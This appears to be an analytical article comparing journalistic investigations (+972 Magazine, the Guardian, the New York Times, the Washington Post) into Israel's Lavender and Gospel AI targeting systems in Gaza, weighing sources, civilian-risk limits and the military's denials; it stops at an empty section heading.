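# Ronen Bergman's reporting and the Lavender and Gospel revelations

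## What +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported

According to Israeli intelligence officers, two Israeli military systems, the Gospel and Lavender, supplied bombing targets during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) processes surveillance data and proposes targets, mainly buildings and other structures. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, though the military describes it as a database for intelligence analysts. In two long reports, published in November 2023 and April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described how officers used both systems. He wrote them for +972 Magazine, an English-language site with a team of Palestinian and Israeli journalists, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. The Guardian published coverage alongside them. In December 2024, a seven-member New York Times team that included Ronen Bergman published its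 own investigation of the same air campaign.

The campaign started on 7 October 2023, the day Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Abraham's first report, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, compared the military's figures with those of earlier wars. Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days (roughly 430 a day), compared with 1,500 in the 11 days of its May 2021 operation (about 136 a day). *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) put the number of targets struck at more than 22,000 by mid-December. Gaza's health authorities counted some 15,000 dead in the first six weeks. By September 2026 their count exceeded 73,000, according to *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026).

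Abraham, an Israeli, also co-directed *No Other Land*, the Oscar-winning documentary about Israeli demolitions in the West Bank. Bergman writes about Israeli intelligence for the New York Times. In the Zero Day interview *The Israeli Intelligence Community’s Long History of Targeted Killings*, he explained how he gets veterans of secret operations to talk.

Air forces fight from a target bank, a stored list of people and places that the military has already researched and vetted for attack. Officers who served in earlier Gaza wars told +972 Magazine that, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after 10 days in 2021. Software that adds targets faster than aircraft can strike them removes that limit. Such software is usually a decision-support system, meaning that it recommends or ranks options while a person formally makes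 the decision. Even in Abraham's account an officer approved each strike, so the dispute is over how much that officer actually decided. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* argues that forces violate the laws of war if they act on a machine's recommendations without sufficient scrutiny and harm civilians as a result.

### The Gospel, November 2023

For the first report, Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community and also drew on Palestinian testimony and official statements. He argued that the army had widened the range of things it would bomb and relaxed its limits on civilian deaths, and that the Gospel then produced enough targets to carry out this policy.

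His sources sorted the targets into four groups: ordinary military targets (such as rocket launchers), tunnels, "power targets" and the family homes of suspected operatives. Power targets are high-rises and public buildings, which the sources said the army hit mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. By the military's count, they made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days. The report links the Gospel most closely to the family homes, which the system automatically recommends as targets. Most senior Hamas officials go underground when a war starts, and the sources said the system let the army find the homes of relatively junior members instead. It is less clear how much the system contributed to the list of high-rises.

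The system grew out of a reorganisation in 2019, when the army set up a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to speed up target production with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the division's machine generated 100 new targets a day in May 2021, whereas the army had previously produced 50 a year in Gaza at times. A source who worked in the division said staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist and superiors judged them by how many they produced. The phrase in the report's title came from a former intelligence officer, who said that a person looks over each target before the attack but need not spend long on it.

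Five sources said that the file on each home includes the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. Commanders then set a general level, such as "Collateral Damage 5", which allowed officers to strike every target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths. Later reporting treats this kind of level as a civilian-risk limit, meaning the number of civilians an officer may knowingly endanger in one strike without higher approval. A security official who had worked on previous operations recalled that a strike on a home with a predicted toll of five used to be approved only if a senior commander lived there.

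The military itself announced on 2 November 2023 that it used the Gospel to produce targets "at a fast pace", but the claim that those targets received little review depends on anonymous testimony. Some of the seven sources also knew the practice from earlier wars and were inferring how it worked in this one, and the security official prefaced his account of the current rules with "to my understanding". The sources for the second report did not have to make such inferences.

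### Lavender, April 2024

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the current war and had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets. In an interview with The New Yorker, *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), he said that the army had called up all six after 7 October, that they belonged to its intelligence directorate, and that one was more senior than the rest. He thought most spoke to him because they knew he was critical of the military and had criticisms of their own, which makes them a self-selected group. Israel's military censor vetted the *‘Lavender’* article, as the law requires for reporting on intelligence, and journalists may not disclose what it removed.

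Before the war, "human target" meant a senior commander whom the army could bomb at home with civilians present. To designate someone a human target, officers had to prove that he belonged to a militant group, find his house, establish how he communicated and learn when he was at home. After 7 October, the sources said, the army extended the category to every member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, whatever their rank. People could do this research for a few dozen commanders but not for tens of thousands of men, many of whom Israel had never routinely tracked. Abraham agreed with The New Yorker's interviewer that AI was the only practical way to carry out the new policy.

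A military data science team trained Lavender on information about known operatives. The software then searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target. +972 Magazine illustrated the method with examples from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, who wrote under a pen name and did not mention Lavender. The incriminating features he lists include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender used features like these, the war would have raised the scores of ordinary people, because they were fleeing their homes and passing phones around.

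A score of this kind also depends on whom the trainers count as a militant. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes the technique as supervised classification and warns that fitting a loose definition, such as being a man of fighting age with a connection to someone in Hamas's administration, is weak evidence that a person is a lawful target. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data science team, said the trainers had defined militants loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers in the training data. He thought this made the system more likely to pick out civilians.

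Four of the six gave the figure of about 37,000 people marked. The senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said this was the system's peak and that the number changed constantly with the threshold. On days when targets ran short, B. said, officers lowered the threshold, and at times the system began marking police officers and civil defence staff. The figure therefore counts potential targets at a low threshold, not strikes or deaths.

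About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged 90 percent to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then authorised sweeping use of the lists. The sample was large enough to estimate the error rate, since with 300 cases, chance alone would shift a result of 90 percent by about three and a half points either way.

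The test measured the share of marked people whom the checkers considered correctly marked, under the threshold and definition used at the time. B. treated the remaining 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing, but "affiliated with Hamas" is a looser standard than membership of that wing, and some of the 90 percent may have met only the looser one. Lowering the threshold later would probably raise the error rate. If 10 percent of the full 37,000 were wrongly marked, that would be about 3,700 people, which fits Abraham's statement to The New Yorker that the military knew the list contained thousands of civilians. The true number could well be higher. The test might also have missed what B. called the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger and the army bombed whoever was carrying it.

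Once the army had approved the lists, the sources said, the only required human check on a junior target was that he was male, since the militant groups' armed wings have no women. One officer, B., estimated that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day, often by listening to a voice. Such a brief check is an obvious place for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as carefully as the decision requires. Abraham told The New Yorker that the rule applied in certain parts of the military and that some lower-ranking officers found it so outrageous that they checked more than it demanded. The military says that an analyst must independently examine every target.

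Officers then entered the name into tracking software. Abraham named one of several such programs, Where's Daddy?, which alerted an officer when a marked person entered his family's house. Surveillance could link almost everyone in Gaza to a home, so a house was the easiest place to find someone. An officer identified as A. said the army bombed homes "as a first option". In the first two weeks, officers added several thousand people to the tracking programs, including Hamas's special forces and everyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said they later added everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

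Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on Lavender's junior targets, to save expensive precision weapons. This spared some junior men who lived in high-rises, because hitting a single floor would have required a more expensive bomb. In a building of a few storeys, an unguided bomb collapsed the whole building on everyone inside. US intelligence estimates, which CNN reported in December 2023, put unguided bombs at about 45 percent of the air-delivered munitions Israel had used in Gaza. That figure is compatible with the sources' account, but it doesn't show which targets the unguided bombs were used on.

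**Estimating the civilian dead.** In previous wars intelligence staff spent a long time establishing who was inside a house. According to the sources in +972 Magazine, software now took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left:

*estimated occupants = pre-war residents × (1 − share evacuated)*

If the army thought an area was half empty, it counted a house with ten residents there as five people. Nobody watched the house to confirm the number. The formula did not account for people moving in, which was common as families sheltered together, so the estimate would still have been five if twenty people had crowded into the house.

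Officers compared the estimate with the civilian-risk limit. For a junior militant, one source put the limit at up to 20 in the first weeks and another at up to 15. B. said it started at 15, fell to five after a week and then rose again, while A. remembered 20 as the rule for most of his service. The numbers were far larger for senior commanders. B. said officers expected to kill more than 100 civilians when they bombed a battalion commander in Shuja'iya on 2 December 2023. Another source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill the brigade commander Ayman Nofal on 17 October. These figures are for expected or authorised deaths, not actual deaths. Residents at the site of the Nofal strike recalled around 50 bodies on the first day of digging, which continued for several more days. +972 Magazine cited the American general Peter Gersten, who said that in the campaign against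 Islamic State the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

Hours could pass between the alert that a target was at home and the strike. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family elsewhere by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families were inside. Three sources said they had witnessed an incident in which the intended target was absent. The army had also stopped routinely checking who had died in strikes on junior targets, a process called bomb damage assessment. Without it, the military had no regular way to learn whether the 90 percent figure was accurate in practice, or whether its estimates of how many people were in a house were close to correct.

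The six sources disagree on how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. An officer identified as E. said that it took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to conserve munitions. But the sources also dated the approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, and one said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking programs a few weeks after that. Abraham told The New Yorker that the practice was extremely prevalent in the first two months. The sources were much firmer about how the procedure worked than about how many people it killed, and none gave a count of strikes that began with Lavender.

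### What the Guardian added

The +972 and Guardian reports on Lavender relied on the same six officers interviewed by Abraham. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, reported that +972 had shared their accounts with the Guardian. The two outlets' agreement on the 37,000 or the 20 seconds is therefore one piece of evidence. The Guardian's decision to publish does suggest that a second set of editors found the material credible, and the newspaper obtained a lengthy statement from the military, which called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The Guardian's 2023 coverage of the Gospel is a separate case, for which the military's own announcement is better corroboration.

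### NAZA, September 2026

Abraham returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a documentary made with Rachel Szor, his co-director on *No Other Land*. The title is the military's acronym for collateral damage. The film premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026. La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026) lists the Guardian and Jim Wilson's company JW Films as producers, so the newspaper is again Abraham's partner and not an outside check on him.

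Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, wrote that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, on Tel Aviv rooftops at night over three years. The directors concealed the soldiers' identities and had already published some of the testimony in reports for +972, Local Call and the Guardian, so the 24 overlap with the earlier sources to an unknown extent. Even if all seven sources for the Gospel report and all six for the Lavender report appear in the film, at least 11 of its witnesses are new to those two stories. The film therefore broadens the evidence, but one journalist still gathered it, and some of the witnesses may not have worked with AI.

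Balmer reported that officers in the film describe an AI-assisted system that identified targets with data from thousands of hacked mobile phones. They say that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, were enough to trigger an airstrike. This closely resembles the 2024 report's description of Where's Daddy?, though that report lacked this detail about the method. Abraham also told Balmer that the expected civilian toll of an attack could sometimes reach 500, which is higher than any figure in the Lavender report.

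Accounts differ on what a "NAZA number" is. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) defines it as the number of civilian deaths the army deems acceptable in a strike, with a baby and an adult each counting as one. Balmer translates the term as expected casualties. The 2023 and 2024 reports distinguished the casualties expected in each house from the maximum allowed for each class of target. The film's testimony is also clearer when read with that distinction.

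The film's larger addition is about what officers knew. In the Lavender report, sources said that software estimated how many people were in a house and nobody checked. One officer in the film says that in hundreds of cases he knew in real time that a family was going about its evening, with a television on or a baby crying, before he cleared the bombing. The accounts are compatible, since a microphone can reveal that a family is present without revealing how many people are there, and different units may have worked differently. But they support different charges, because relying on a bad formula suggests recklessness about who would die, while listening in suggests knowledge. Abraham and Szor go further and conclude that the killing itself was the purpose. Their interpretation of the testimony goes beyond what Abraham's sources said in 2024, when an officer identified as D. saw an element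 of revenge in the policy but stressed that nobody had explicitly told the officers that revenge was the aim.

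## What Bergman and the New York Times found, and how it compares

Nearly all the testimony about Lavender came from Abraham's reporting until 26 December 2024, when the New York Times published *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Seven reporters wrote it: Patrick Kingsley, Natan Odenheimer, Bilal Shbair, Ronen Bergman, John Ismay, Sheera Frenkel and Adam Sella. They interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 people who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets, and they reviewed military records. Abraham's Lavender report starts with the software, while the Times article starts with the rules of engagement and treats AI as one of several reasons the bombing killed so many civilians.

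The whole team produced the findings. Bergman had reported on the use of AI in a killing before. In *The Scientist and the A.I.-Assisted, Remote-Control Killing Machine* (2021), he and Farnaz Fassihi reported that Israel had shot the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a machine gun that an operator fired remotely with the help of AI.

### The orders of October 2023

The military leadership issued the most important order at 1 p.m. on 7 October, according to Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* (2024). It authorised mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of military targets and to put up to 20 civilians at risk in each strike. The Reuters summary in The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* explains that officers could now bomb a rank-and-file militant at home among his relatives and neighbours,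 whereas previously they had to wait until he was alone outside.

In earlier wars with Hamas, the air force often could not carry out a strike unless it knew that no civilians would be harmed. The Jerusalem Post reports that exceptions allowed up to five civilian deaths and, on rare occasions, ten. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat.

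A limit on civilian deaths per strike does not limit the total. In +972 Magazine's *PODCAST TRANSCRIPT*, Abraham recalls that he used to point out to his sources that if the army suspected 40,000 men and could kill up to 20 civilians in each man's house, the rule would in theory permit 800,000 civilian deaths, more than a third of Gaza's population.

Common Dreams' *Times Report on IDF's Lack of Civilian Protections in Gaza* describes an order of 8 October that allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Twenty-five strikes at the limit of 20 civilians each would have reached that cap. By the military's count, it hit 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 540 a day. At that rate, the cap allowed an average of less than one endangered civilian per target. The military removed the cap after two days, and from then on the total depended on how many targets officers could find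 and approve.

Israel fired about 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war, more than in the following eight months combined. At that pace the military exhausted its target bank and, according to Israel Hayom, turned to a new AI system to find more targets. Abraham's sources described the same sequence.

The military also cut back on "roof knocks", the warning shots that had given residents time to leave a building. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* describes one case from the investigation. A senior Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander survived an attempt on his life in 2014 because of warnings meant for civilians. In 2023 the military struck without warning and killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. Five senior officers separately described the mood in the military as *harbu darbu*, slang for attacking an enemy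 without restraint. The Times team also found commanders who tried hard to keep to the old standards.

The limits were higher still for Hamas leaders, and on a few occasions senior commanders approved strikes that they knew could endanger more than 100 civilians. In November 2023, the military halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk in strikes on junior targets to ten, which had been a rare exception in earlier wars.

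Outside counts of the dead fit this timeline. Airwars, a conflict monitor in London, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* quotes the Times as saying this was almost five times the number the group had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. The counts are good evidence that the bombing was unusually deadly, but they can't show how many deaths officers expected or whether software had picked the target.

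### Counting civilians by phone

Whether a strike fell within the limit depended on an estimate of how many people were inside the building. Abraham's sources had already described the basic calculation, and the Times investigation explained where the army got its figure for the share of residents who had left.

The army's map of Gaza splits the territory into 620 sectors, each covering several city blocks. As the legal journal Just Security sets out, software used the signals reaching cellphone towers to estimate how many phones were active in each one. The military then compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to work out what proportion of residents remained, and officers assumed that the people in any given building had left at the same rate as everyone else in the sector. In simplified form:

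*estimated occupants = pre-war residents × (phone use now ÷ phone use before the war)*

The 620 sectors held 2.3 million people before the war, an average of about 3,700 each, so officers were applying a rate for thousands of people to a single house.

The strike on the Malaka family's home shows how far off the model's estimates could be. Sixteen people lived there before the war, but 52 were inside at the time of the strike, and at least 42 of them died. If, for illustration, phone use suggested that 75 percent of the sector had left, the model would have predicted four people in the house (16 × 0.25), one-thirteenth of the actual number. Even if nobody had left the sector, the model would have predicted 16, still under the original limit of 20, so a better departure rate would not have solved the problem. The model would have predicted 52 only if phone use in the sector had risen to more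 than three times its pre-war level.

Phones are a poor proxy for people where electricity is scarce and networks often fail, since a family with dead batteries appears to have left. But even a perfect figure for the sector would mislead, because displaced families crowd together. Suppose ten houses have 16 residents each, and three-quarters of the residents leave. The 40 who stay might all shelter in one house. The model predicts four people in every house, which is correct on average. But an officer who waits for a militant to come home is likely to bomb the house with 40 people in it, because he isn't choosing among the ten at random.

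The army kept using phone data in this way after both investigations had appeared. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* reports that the army labelled whole neighbourhoods "green", meaning clear of residents, based on phone patterns over a wide area. Two intelligence sources said the army did so knowing that many of the houses it bombed were full. If they are right, the army could no longer blame the error on haste in the first weeks of the war.

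### The April 2025 report

Frenkel and Odenheimer returned to the subject in *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (2025), which does not carry Bergman's byline. They spoke to nine Israeli and American officials, and their main example was the search for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza.

In late October 2023 Israeli intelligence was intercepting Biari's calls but could not tell where in the tunnels he was. According to Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, engineers in Unit 8200 added AI to an audio tool that was about ten years old but had not yet been used in the field. The tool analysed sounds such as sonic booms and airstrikes to estimate where a call was coming from. In principle this works because the air force knows when and where its bombs explode. Sound travels about 340 metres per second,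 so the delay before the phone picks up an explosion gives its distance from the blast, and several explosions together narrow down its position.

The result was an approximate location in a crowded area. Israel bombed the area on 31 October, despite warnings about how many people were there, and killed Biari. Airwars counts at least 126 civilians dead, 68 of them children, along with 12 to 24 fighters. The number of militants killed is disputed, and Ynet says around 50 other Hamas members died.

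This was a different use of AI from Lavender. Israel already knew who Biari was and wanted to find him, so there was no risk of an algorithm mistaking a civilian for a militant. The tool made the strike possible, but the high death toll also required a decision to accept it. Abraham says that for commanders such as Biari, the military authorised the killing of hundreds of civilians.

Other tools in the April report made more ordinary mistakes. Cameras at the crossings between northern and southern Gaza fed a facial recognition system that worked poorly on covered faces, and soldiers arrested and interrogated Palestinians it had wrongly flagged. Unit 8200 also built an Arabic chatbot for searching its databases. It handled slang poorly and sometimes returned pictures of pipes when analysts searched for weapons, and officers who specialised in dialects had to correct it. Several of these systems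 came out of an innovation centre called the Studio, where the unit worked with people from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta.

### Comparing the two accounts

The Forward wrote that the December investigation "confirms and deepens" earlier work by Israeli outlets, including +972. Abraham says the Times later confirmed his report of a 20-civilian limit. That is a fair description of the reporting on the limit, but the Times's findings match his much less closely on the AI systems.

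| Claim | +972 Magazine | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a junior militant | 15 or 20, depending on the source | 20 from 7 October, halved from November |
| Limit for a senior commander | More than 100, and about 300 in one case | More than 100 on a few occasions |
| Strikes on family homes | The "first option" | Permitted under the 7 October order |
| What Lavender is | A machine that scores and marks people | A database of phone numbers and addresses (December 2024); an AI system that predicts membership (April 2025) |
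| What the Gospel does | Recommends mainly buildings | Cross-references intelligence from several sources |
| Checks on a Lavender listing | Only that the target was male | Varied, with some units treating a listing as enough |
| Why the military used unguided bombs | To save expensive weapons for important targets | A shortage of guidance kits |
| 37,000 marked, 10 percent errors, 20 seconds per target | Reported | Absent |
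| Where's Daddy? | Named | Not named |

The two accounts agree on the maximum limit but not on how the limit changed. Abraham's source B. remembered it dropping sharply after a week and later rising, while the Times describes a limit of 20 that lasted until November. Both could be accurate, because the 7 October order set what mid-ranking officers were allowed to do, and a unit or commander could have imposed a stricter limit for a while. The Times is the better source for the formal rule, since it can date the order to the hour. B.'s memory is useful evidence of what the rule was like to work under.

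The December investigation describes Lavender as something close to an address book of suspected militants. If that were all it was, its main weakness would be outdated entries, such as a phone that had changed hands. A system that infers who belongs to Hamas from patterns in people's data can make a worse mistake by listing someone who never had anything to do with the group.

The Times's later report is closer to Abraham's version. According to Ynet's summary, Lavender used a database of confirmed Hamas members to help predict who else might belong, was not flawless, and helped select targets for airstrikes early in the war. +972 had described essentially the same method a year earlier, along with scores from 1 to 100 and an adjustable threshold, which the summary does not mention. The two descriptions in the Times are easier to reconcile than they look. A system of this kind learns from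 one list and produces another, so an officer who only looked up names in it might reasonably think of it as a database. On balance, the evidence favours +972's account of what the software did.

It is harder to tell whether the two accounts of the Gospel agree. Software that combines several kinds of intelligence could well recommend buildings to bomb, so the Times may be describing the system's inputs and +972 its outputs. But the Times gives the Gospel a much smaller role, and its reporting does not support Abraham's description of a system whose main job was to recommend family homes as targets.

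The Times probably gives the better picture of the checks across the military as a whole. Its reporters spoke to several times as many people involved in targeting as Abraham did, and they found that practice differed between units, as one would expect in a large organisation improvising under pressure. Abraham's six officers may have come disproportionately from the units with the loosest checks. His own statements have also varied. He told The New Yorker that the minimal check applied in certain parts of the military, but in the podcast he calls it the only form of supervision for many months, without limiting the claim to those parts.

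Both accounts say that in some units a Lavender listing was enough to treat a man as a target. The Times credits +972 for this point, so its report is somewhat weaker as independent confirmation here than on the civilian-risk order, which the Times discovered itself. Neither outlet says how many strikes were carried out on that basis.

Abraham's sources attributed the use of unguided bombs to cost. The Times reported that the air force was running short of the kits that turn an unguided bomb into a guided one. The two explanations are compatible, since a shortage is a reason to ration, and one of Abraham's officers also mentioned the need to conserve munitions. But the Times's account implies that the air force had limited options once it had chosen to bomb at that rate, whereas Abraham's sources describe a deliberate judgement that a junior militant was not worth a guided bomb, whatever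 the danger to his neighbours.

The best-known numbers about Lavender, the 37,000, the 10 percent and the 20 seconds, still depend on Abraham's six officers. They do not appear in the Times, but that does not mean its reporters looked for them and found them false. The same is largely true of Where's Daddy?, although the Times's finding that the military began striking rank-and-file militants at home makes some such tracking tool more plausible, because an officer would need a way to know when the man was there.

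The two outlets could have some of the same sources. Both relied on anonymous people who had worked on targeting in the same war, and an officer willing to speak to one reporter may be willing to speak to another. Abraham says he usually found his sources himself, through chains of introductions, and that they ranged from people who felt guilty to people who saw nothing wrong with what they were doing.

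Any overlap between the Times's sources and Abraham's could only be partial. The Times spoke to at least 26 people who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Even if these included all six officers from Abraham's Lavender report and seven different people from his Gospel report, at least 13 would still be new. The Times also had records and access to senior officials, and the military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. The case for the looser limits therefore no longer depends on who spoke to Abraham. Overlap is a more serious risk for the claim that a Lavender listing could be enough, because a handful of officers from the same few units could have supplied both accounts.

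## The Israeli military's denials, tested against the reporting

The Israeli military says software only sorts intelligence, analysts decide who is a target, and commanders judge each strike separately with advice from lawyers. An officer who saw one step of that process could honestly misdescribe the rest. The military has held this position since Abraham's Lavender report appeared, although it has significantly changed the wording of some denials.

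### What the military has said

In April 2024 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers could attack. It also denied using any AI that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said analysts had to verify each target independently and commanders had to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

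In its December 2024 reply to the Times, the IDF put more weight on circumstances, arguing that the conditions of this war affected which targets it chose and which precautions were feasible. About 3,000 attackers had crossed the border on 7 October while militants fired almost 3,000 rockets in a few hours. According to the Times, the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed. The military also said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

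In January the IDF (2025) published a longer reply, confirming that the invasion had required "an immediate adjustment" of its regulations. It argued that comparisons with earlier wars were misleading, because Israel was now trying to destroy Hamas's army and government, and Hamas had spent 16 years building its forces among civilians. Under those conditions, it said, the same legal rules could lead to far more strikes and deaths. That is a reasonable objection to inferring illegality from the number of strikes, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the new rules.

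On 1 October 2026, three weeks after *NAZA* premiered, the military issued a seven-point statement about the film. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reproduced the points, which in summary are:

1. Binding directives distinguish militants from civilians and forbid deliberate strikes on civilians.
2. The military never planned, approved or carried out a strike that it expected to kill 500 civilians, or anything close to that.
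3. AI has never independently selected targets.
4. Binding directives never gave automatic authorisation to endanger a fixed number of civilians, such as 20 for a junior militant or 200 for a senior commander.
5. Lavender is a database that helps analysts, not a database of approved targets.
6. Binding directives do not let forces treat an evacuation warning as permission to disregard civilians who stay behind.
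7. The military assesses the aftermath of its strikes, including harm to civilians.

Three of these points describe the contents of binding directives. Officers can break a directive, so those points could be true even if practice differed.

### AI and the choice of targets

Abraham's account is compatible with the military's statement that AI has never independently selected targets. The officers he cites said that a person approved every strike, but complained that this person sometimes did little more than confirm that the target was male. The most useful figure would be how often officers rejected the software's recommendations. The military has not released it, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

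The claim that superiors would have overruled a careless analyst is hard to test. Three officers told the Times that in some units a Lavender listing was enough to confirm someone as a militant. In January 2025 the military replied that it knew of no such cases, that they would breach its protocols, and that the three officers might not have known about later checks by commanders. If the military knew of no such cases, it also had no examples of a superior catching one.

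Within days of the Times investigation, the Washington Post ran its own, which the NZ Herald republished. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained internal documents. Three sources told the Post that Lavender scored people on features like those described in a book by Unit 8200's commander, which +972 had cited. The book did not mention Lavender, so these sources supply a link that was missing from Abraham's account.

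The Post's sources also described weaker checks. Two of them said that analysts originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the military cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. These accounts support Abraham's reporting on the weakest checks. But the Post also reported that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours, far longer than B.'s 20 seconds, so his experience was probably not typical of the whole military.

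The Post's sources described the Gospel as software that used hundreds of predictive algorithms to propose the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vetted each proposal, and a senior officer added those that passed to the target bank. That matches +972's description of a system that recommends targets, but not its emphasis on family homes. Predictions from other programs fed into the Gospel, so the division between one system for buildings and another for people may be less clear than +972 suggested. The Post noted that the military, in its November 2023 announcement, said the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

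Some of Unit 8200's leaders had worried about this kind of software for years. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, reorganised the unit around engineering, cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders who seemed resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60 percent of the staff worked in engineering and technical roles, twice the share a decade earlier. An internal audit found that some Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang.

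A more serious problem for the military's defence is that, according to a former senior official, reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. A commander who doesn't know that a finding is a machine's prediction can't treat it with extra caution. The military told the Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced civilian harm. Yet Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* reports that after 7 October the unit looked for more Arabic speakers, including some to critique its AI systems.

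The clearest evidence against the April 2024 denial comes from one of the military's own officers. That month the Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified as Colonel Yoav. He described the same steps that Abraham's sources later attributed to Lavender: starting with a list of known militants, producing a ranking and applying a threshold. He said the unit had used the method in Gaza in May 2021, and he stressed that people made the decisions. The talk shows that the military had built software to predict who was a militant. He did not name Lavender, however, and because he spoke before the war, the talk can't show how officers used the scores after 7 October.

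By 2026 officials had narrowed their denial. In Ben Kimon's Hebrew article *The technology at the centre of the NAZA storm* (2026), security officials accepted that the military uses algorithms to incriminate targets, but said that at least two people are involved before any strike. The seven points deny only that AI selects targets independently, and do not repeat the 2024 denial that the military uses AI to predict who is a militant. The narrower denial is credible, unlike the 2024 one.

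### How many civilians an officer could endanger

The military denied that officers had automatic authorisation to endanger a fixed number of civilians. That denial conflicts with the order of 7 October 2023, whose contents the Times says it verified with officers who knew them. The Times reported that military protocol had four levels of risk, which allowed no civilian deaths, up to five, up to 10 or up to 20, and that the highest level became the standard that day.

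The military answers that people have mistaken an approval threshold for permission. An officer who stays below the threshold must still judge whether the harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For a minor target, even five deaths might be too many.

The distinction matters in law, and it makes the word "automatic" easy to deny. But under either description, a mid-ranking officer could approve, without asking a superior, a strike he expected to kill 20 civilians. How much his judgement restrained him would depend on the time and information he had. In its January 2025 reply, the military accepts that officers could not use the better methods of estimating civilian harm in certain phases of the war, but argues that this broke no law. The military could settle much of the dispute by publishing the order.

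The denials about larger strikes also depend on careful wording. In January 2025 the military said it had never authorised an attack likely to endanger more than 100 people when the only aim was to kill one Hamas commander. It acknowledged attacking senior figures who were operating with other militants from important military infrastructure. The Times based its finding about strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians on four officers, three of whom named the strike on Ibrahim Biari. Both accounts can be true if the military counts the fighters and tunnels around Biari as part of the target.

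A witness in *NAZA* says that the military once approved the deaths of 500 civilians. The military called this "completely false" in Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). One anonymous witness is weak evidence for so extreme a figure, and the highest specific approval in Abraham's earlier reports was about 300. The military also says that nobody has credibly alleged a strike with anything near 500 deaths. That does not refute the witness, who was describing an approval. Grobman points out in *NAZA’s allegation of a system* (2026) that the witness did not know how many people died. The military itself had argued in January 2025 that the relevant number is the estimate before a strike, not the result.

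The Times's figure of 500 was a daily total for all strikes, so this denial does not address it. Military officials told the newspaper that the daily cap was a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, warned that officers might have read it as a quota.

### What intelligence officers could see

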